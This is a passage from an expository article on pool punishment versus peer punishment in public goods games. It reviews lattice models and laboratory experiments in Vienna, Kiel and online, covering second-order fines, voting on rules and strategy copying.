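Szolnoki and colleagues did not test the second result, because their fund never fines cooperators or peer punishers. The border payoffs suggest it would hold here too. Suppose the fund charged peer punishers the same flat fine b in every game that includes a pool punisher. Along a straight border with no defectors nearby, each pool punisher would pay 5g and each peer punisher on the other side would pay 4b. Pool punishers would then spread if b exceeded 1.25g.

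Peer punishers might retaliate by fining pool punishers for not punishing in person. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* leaves this out, and its supplement explains why it makes no difference in a well-mixed population with rare exploration. When only the two kinds of punisher are present, there are no defectors to punish, so peer punishers never see pool punishers fail to punish in person. On a lattice, defectors are often nearby, so retaliation could slow the spread of pool punishers.

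Suppressing peer punishers is also risky if nothing replaces them. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, an outside institution can fine peer punishers, much as a state might prosecute vigilantes. When it did, peer enforcement collapsed and cooperation fell. A fund that fines peer punishers avoids this outcome only if it also fines defectors heavily enough to keep them out.

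## Experiments with people

Researchers have had students play the game for money to test whether a punishment fund needs to fine contributors who don't pay for it. People can think ahead or care about fairness, whereas the models' players only copy whoever earns more.

Yamagishi reported an early experiment of this kind in *The provision of a sanctioning system as a public good* (1986). Japanese participants could voluntarily contribute to a shared project and, separately, to a system that fined low contributors. Yamagishi expected people to support the system if they realised that goodwill alone would not produce cooperation. A later replication with 48 groups of four North Americans gave the same main results. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese did and cooperated more when there was no sanctioning system, but the expected difference in how much the two groups paid towards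 one did not appear.

Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2019), in *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, also found that players voluntarily kept up a sanctioning scheme when doing so cost little relative to the project's benefits. In the models, too, a smaller fee g gives players less reason to leave the fund.

### The Mutual Aid game

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, designed an experiment around the predictions of Sigmund and colleagues. They divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14. Each group played 50 rounds of the others-only public goods game, which the researchers call the Mutual Aid game, with c = 1 and r = 3.

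In each round, players received 3 units of money, worth 10 euro cents each, and chose one of four options:

| Option | How punishment works | Income if everyone contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Game without punishment | None | 5 |
| Game with peer punishment | After seeing the number of defectors, a contributor can pay 0.5 per defector to fine each of them 1 | 5 |
| Game with a fund | Contributors can pay 0.5 in advance, and each payment adds 1 to the fine | 4.5 if everyone also pays the fee |
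| Stay out | None | 3.5 |

Those who chose the same game played it together, separately from the rest of their group. Participants could not communicate or find out who had done what. After each round, they saw how many people had chosen each strategy and what that strategy had earned, and they had 15 seconds to choose again. Before the experiment, they played 25 practice rounds.

The fund fined only defectors in nine of the groups, and in the other nine it fined everyone who had not paid both the contribution and the fee. In both treatments, about 55 per cent of players chose peer punishment in the first round and about a third chose the fund. By round 50, the fund's share had fallen to 19 per cent where it fined only defectors and risen to 63 per cent where it also fined cooperators. Most of this rise took place in the first 20 rounds.

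Zhang and colleagues counted a group as settled if a majority chose the same game in each of the last ten rounds:

| Where the group settled | Fund fines only defectors | Fund also fines cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| On the fund | 0 groups | 6 groups |
| On peer punishment | 3 groups | 3 groups |
| Nowhere | 6 groups | 0 groups |

When the fund fined only defectors, players who had chosen the game with the fund paid the fee in only 54 of 1,149 decisions. The nine groups played 450 rounds in total, so the fund was empty in at least 88 per cent of rounds. In the models, cooperators gradually replace punishers in a working fund, but in the Vienna experiment the fund rarely operated.

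When the fund also fined cooperators, players who chose it paid the fee in 3,155 of 3,174 decisions. Over all 50 rounds, players contributed to the project in 88 per cent of decisions when cooperators faced fines and in 49 per cent when they didn't. Without those fines, three-quarters of players contributed in the first round, but about half of those contributors later stopped.

### Why peer punishment lasted longer than expected

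According to the theory, a fund that fines everyone outside it should eventually displace peer punishment. In the experiment, peer punishment declined slowly, and a third of the players still chose it in the last round.

In the treatment where the fund also fined cooperators, players in the peer punishment game imposed fines in only 9 per cent of their decisions and defected in 16 per cent. One punisher is enough to make defecting no more profitable than contributing, because the fine of 1 equals the contribution saved, and with two punishers a defector earns less than a contributor. A few punishers can therefore deter defection, although they earned an average of 3.78, against 4.77 for players who contributed but did not punish.

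Zhang and colleagues suggest that peer punishment did well because it has no running costs once everyone contributes and because their design ruled out retaliation. The average incomes support the first explanation. Players earned 4.49 in the peer punishment game and 4.46 in the game with the fund, so they had almost no financial reason to switch between the two.

Separating the games probably mattered too. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, everyone plays together, and the fund displaces peer punishers by fining them. In Vienna, the fund could not fine anyone who had chosen a different game, so it could attract them only by offering a higher income. If this explanation is right, peer punishment should do much worse when everyone plays the same game.

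### Putting both kinds of punishment in one game

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, had already run such an experiment, with 20 groups of five. Six groups could use only peer punishment, six could use only a punishment fund, and eight could use both in the same game. Contributing cost €0.50, and the total contributions were multiplied by 3.1 and split equally among all participants. Paying into the fund cost another €0.50 and added €1 to each fine. Players who stayed out of the game received €0.40.

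After two practice games, each group played ten rounds in which only defectors faced fines, then 15 in which cooperators who didn't punish faced them too. In the eight groups with both kinds of punishment, the second rule increased payments into the fund and reduced peer punishment almost to zero. Over the last ten rounds, most of a group's players paid into the fund in 87.5 per cent of rounds, and three or more never used peer punishment in the same round.

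The players did not choose the rule, so the word "prefer" in the paper's title could mislead. Once the other four members have paid into the fund, a fifth who refuses saves €0.50 but loses €4, so paying is the only sensible choice, even for someone who would rather have no fund.

The fund was also expensive. When everyone contributed, each player earned €0.55 if all paid the fee and €1.05 if nobody punished. In groups with only the fund, average income fell by about a third after the rule change, although defection also fell.

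Before the rule change, the eight groups with both options used the fund slightly more than peer punishment, although the model predicts the opposite. They also cooperated more than the groups that had only a fund. On the lattice, however, adding peer punishers to a population with a fund can leave only defectors for some sizes of fine.

All groups played under the two rules in the same order, so some of the change could have come from experience. This is less likely because the groups with only peer punishment did not change their behaviour significantly when the rule changed. But the sample was small, with six or eight groups per treatment. In the groups that had only a fund, most players paid into it in 83 per cent of the last ten rounds, and even this did not differ significantly from 50 per cent.

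### Would people choose to be fined for not paying?

Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, let players choose the rule themselves. They put 125 biology students in Kiel into groups of five. The game used the same contribution and multiplier as the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, but the fund worked differently. The players who paid into it shared most of its costs, and everyone learned whether anyone had paid before deciding whether to contribute to the game.

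The fine no longer grew with the number of payers either. One payer was enough to establish the fund, which imposed a flat fine of €1 for each offence. This fund is similar to the visible fund in the model of Schoenmakers and colleagues, where opportunists contribute only if someone has paid. If the fund fines only defectors, each player hopes that somebody else will pay. Hilbe and colleagues calculated that fully rational players would each pay with a probability of 25.6 per cent, so at least one of the five would pay in 77 per cent of rounds.

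The students first tried both rules, with these results in the second block of ten rounds:

| Fund fines | Players who contributed | Average income | Predicted income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors only | 61.4% | €0.63 | €0.73 |
| Defectors and those who don't pay the fee | 96.5% | €0.86 | €0.90 |

Cooperation was much lower without the second-order fine, but it did not collapse. The fine raised incomes in this experiment, whereas it reduced them in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, because the fees differed. When all five members paid, each paid €0.15 in this experiment and €0.50 in the earlier one. Making everyone join a fund costs little if additional members reduce the fee for the rest.

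For the last 15 rounds, the students could choose between the two rules. In ten groups, each player chose a rule every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. The other 15 groups held one secret ballot, and everyone had to follow the majority's choice for all 15 rounds.

All ten groups that chose individually had earned more under the second-order fine, but in eight of them most players at first chose the fund without it. Support for the fine grew from 20 per cent in the first five rounds to 55 per cent in the last five. Of the groups that held a ballot, 12 of 15 voted for the fine straight away. Their players earned an average of €0.86 over the block, compared with €0.64 for those who chose individually.

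In questionnaires, players who chose individually said they had hoped that everyone would eventually play fair without a fund. Only one of the 25 groups cooperated in all 15 rounds without anyone paying for a fund, and that group had voted against the second-order fine.

The ballot differed from individual choice in two ways, and the experiment can't show which mattered. It committed players for 15 rounds, which may have made them think further ahead, and it bound the other members too. A player who votes for the fine gives up the chance to avoid the fee but ensures that nobody else can avoid it either. Hilbe and colleagues consider both explanations possible.

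### Whom should a fund with little money fine first?

In these experiments, the fund could always afford its fines. In *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017) gave the fund a limited budget, much as Perc did on the lattice, and asked whom it should fine first. Their 288 students played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, a player could contribute up to 20 tokens to a project that multiplied them by 1.6, and then pay up to 9 tokens into the fund. The fund took tokens from the lowest contributors or the lowest fee-payers, one after the other, until its money ran out.

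In the first experiment, taking one token from a player cost the fund one token. A fund that first fined people who hadn't paid the fee, and then those who hadn't contributed, received more support and led to higher contributions. A fund that used the opposite order did no better than one that never fined non-payers.

The order of punishment matters. Suppose three players pay the full fee of 9 tokens, which gives the fund 27, and the fourth pays nothing. One of the payers contributes 10 tokens to the project, and the other three players contribute 20 each. Each player receives 28 tokens from the project, which leaves the low contributor with 38 in all. If the fund punishes low contributors first, it spends its 27 tokens on this player, and the one who didn't pay the fee is not punished. If it punishes non-payers first, the fourth player loses 27 tokens after saving only 9.

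In the second experiment, each token in the fund could take three from a player. The fund in the example could then take up to 81 tokens, enough to take everything from both players, whichever it fined first. As this suggests, the order made no difference. Groups contributed almost everything under either order, but much less when the fund fined only low contributors.

In the first experiment, one fund punished only those who didn't pay its fee. Players supported it about as much as they supported the most successful fund, but they contributed little to the project. A fund can therefore get people to pay for it without benefiting them, as the coordination game between punishers and non-punishers implies. Ozono and colleagues note that a ruler who could keep the unspent money would have good reason to run such a fund.

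In the first experiment, even the most successful order did not significantly raise group income, because players kept paying into the fund after everyone had begun to contribute.

### When peer punishment makes groups better off

The largest recent experiment on punishment tested only peer punishment, with no punishment fund or network of neighbours. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*) recruited 7,100 people online and ran 360 versions of the game, half with punishment and half without. They varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk.

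In the first wave of 320 versions, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the maximum. But the fines and the cost of imposing them exceeded the gains from the extra contributions. On a scale where 0 is the group's income if nobody contributes and 1 is its income if everyone contributes fully, punishment lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second wave, which repeated each of 40 new versions 8 to 12 times, the average fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

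The effect of punishment varied widely between settings. In one setting of the second wave, punishment raised income on this scale from 0.63 to 0.81, and in another it lowered income from 0.72 to 0.40. Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave to predict how well groups in the second would do with punishment. The model explained about half of the variation. None of the 553 people who attempted the same task, including 53 academics, did better than the model.

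Communication was the most useful predictor. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled the data on whether players could chat, the model's error rose by 60 per cent. The next most useful feature was whether players' money started in the common project or in their own accounts, and scrambling that raised the error by 18 per cent. Punishment worked better when players could talk, and longer games made it more effective only when they could.

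Knowing the size of a fine relative to its cost barely improved the predictions, which is surprising given how much depends on that ratio in the models. Alsobay and colleagues think the surrounding conditions may matter more than the fine itself, but they also say their statistical model may have missed the fine's effect.

These results complicate the comparison between peer punishment and a fund. The students in Vienna and Kiel could not talk to one another, so the Vienna experiment tested peer punishment in conditions where it tends to do poorly. But it also favoured peer punishment, because players could fine only defectors and could not take revenge. Talking might help people run a fund too, but the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues can't show this. MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) reports that the researchers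 warn against applying the findings directly to policy, because real situations differ so much from these games.

### Do people copy whoever earns more?

Zhang and colleagues checked whether their students copied successful strategies, as players in the models do. Of 2,850 changes of strategy, 71 per cent were to a strategy that had just earned more, and 60 per cent were to the one that had earned the most. Players who already had the highest payoff kept their strategy 86 per cent of the time.

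The design encouraged players to copy successful strategies. They saw every strategy's payoff but no information about individuals, and had only 15 seconds to decide. Copying success can establish a fund under these conditions, but the experiment doesn't show how much people copy when they know whom they are dealing with or have time to think.

Players also experimented far more than the models usually assume. About 8 or 9 per cent of all decisions, depending on which of the paper's counts is used, were switches to a strategy that had earned no more than the player's current one. In Sigmund and colleagues' simulations, even much rarer random switching destroyed cooperation under peer punishment, but cooperation was far more resistant under a fund that also fined cooperators.

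The Vienna results partly resemble those of the simulations with frequent switching. When the fund fined only defectors, six of nine groups never settled and contributions declined. When it also fined cooperators, contributions stayed high throughout. But most players in the simulations stayed out after cooperation collapsed, compared with only about one in six in Vienna.

The Kiel students' behaviour differed more from the models. Most of those who chose individually started with the rule under which they had earned less and moved gradually towards the other. Students who voted mostly chose the better rule at once, without seeing anyone else succeed with it in that block. A model in which people only copy higher earners would not explain the first group's reluctance or the second group's foresight.

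### What a test of the spatial models would need

None of these experiments tests whether local interaction can replace the second-order fine. In Vienna, players could join and copy anyone in their group of 12 to 14. The other pool-punishment experiments used groups of four or five in which everyone could affect everyone else. Separate patches of punishers and cooperators can't form in such a group, so punishers can't gain an advantage by weakening only the defectors near them. Ozono and colleagues described pool punishment in spatial structures as "an interesting future research direction".

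In a direct test, every player would have fixed neighbours and overlapping groups, as on the lattice. The fund would fine only defectors, and only in groups where someone had paid. Players would see only their neighbours' payoffs. A second set of players would have the same fee, fine and group size but new co-players every round. If local interaction protects the fund, more people should keep paying in the first set than in the second.

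Such an experiment could test only the early stages of what the models predict. All 7,100 participants recruited by Alsobay and colleagues would fill a square lattice of about 84 by 84. In the simulations, the stable cycle failed to form from a random start even on a 390 by 390 lattice.

Frequent experimentation would also make the test harder. Unlike players on the simulated lattice, real players can stop paying the fee even when all their neighbours pay it. If they did this as often as the Vienna students tried strategies that earned no more than their current one, cooperators would keep appearing inside patches of punishers, where the lattice does not protect punishers.
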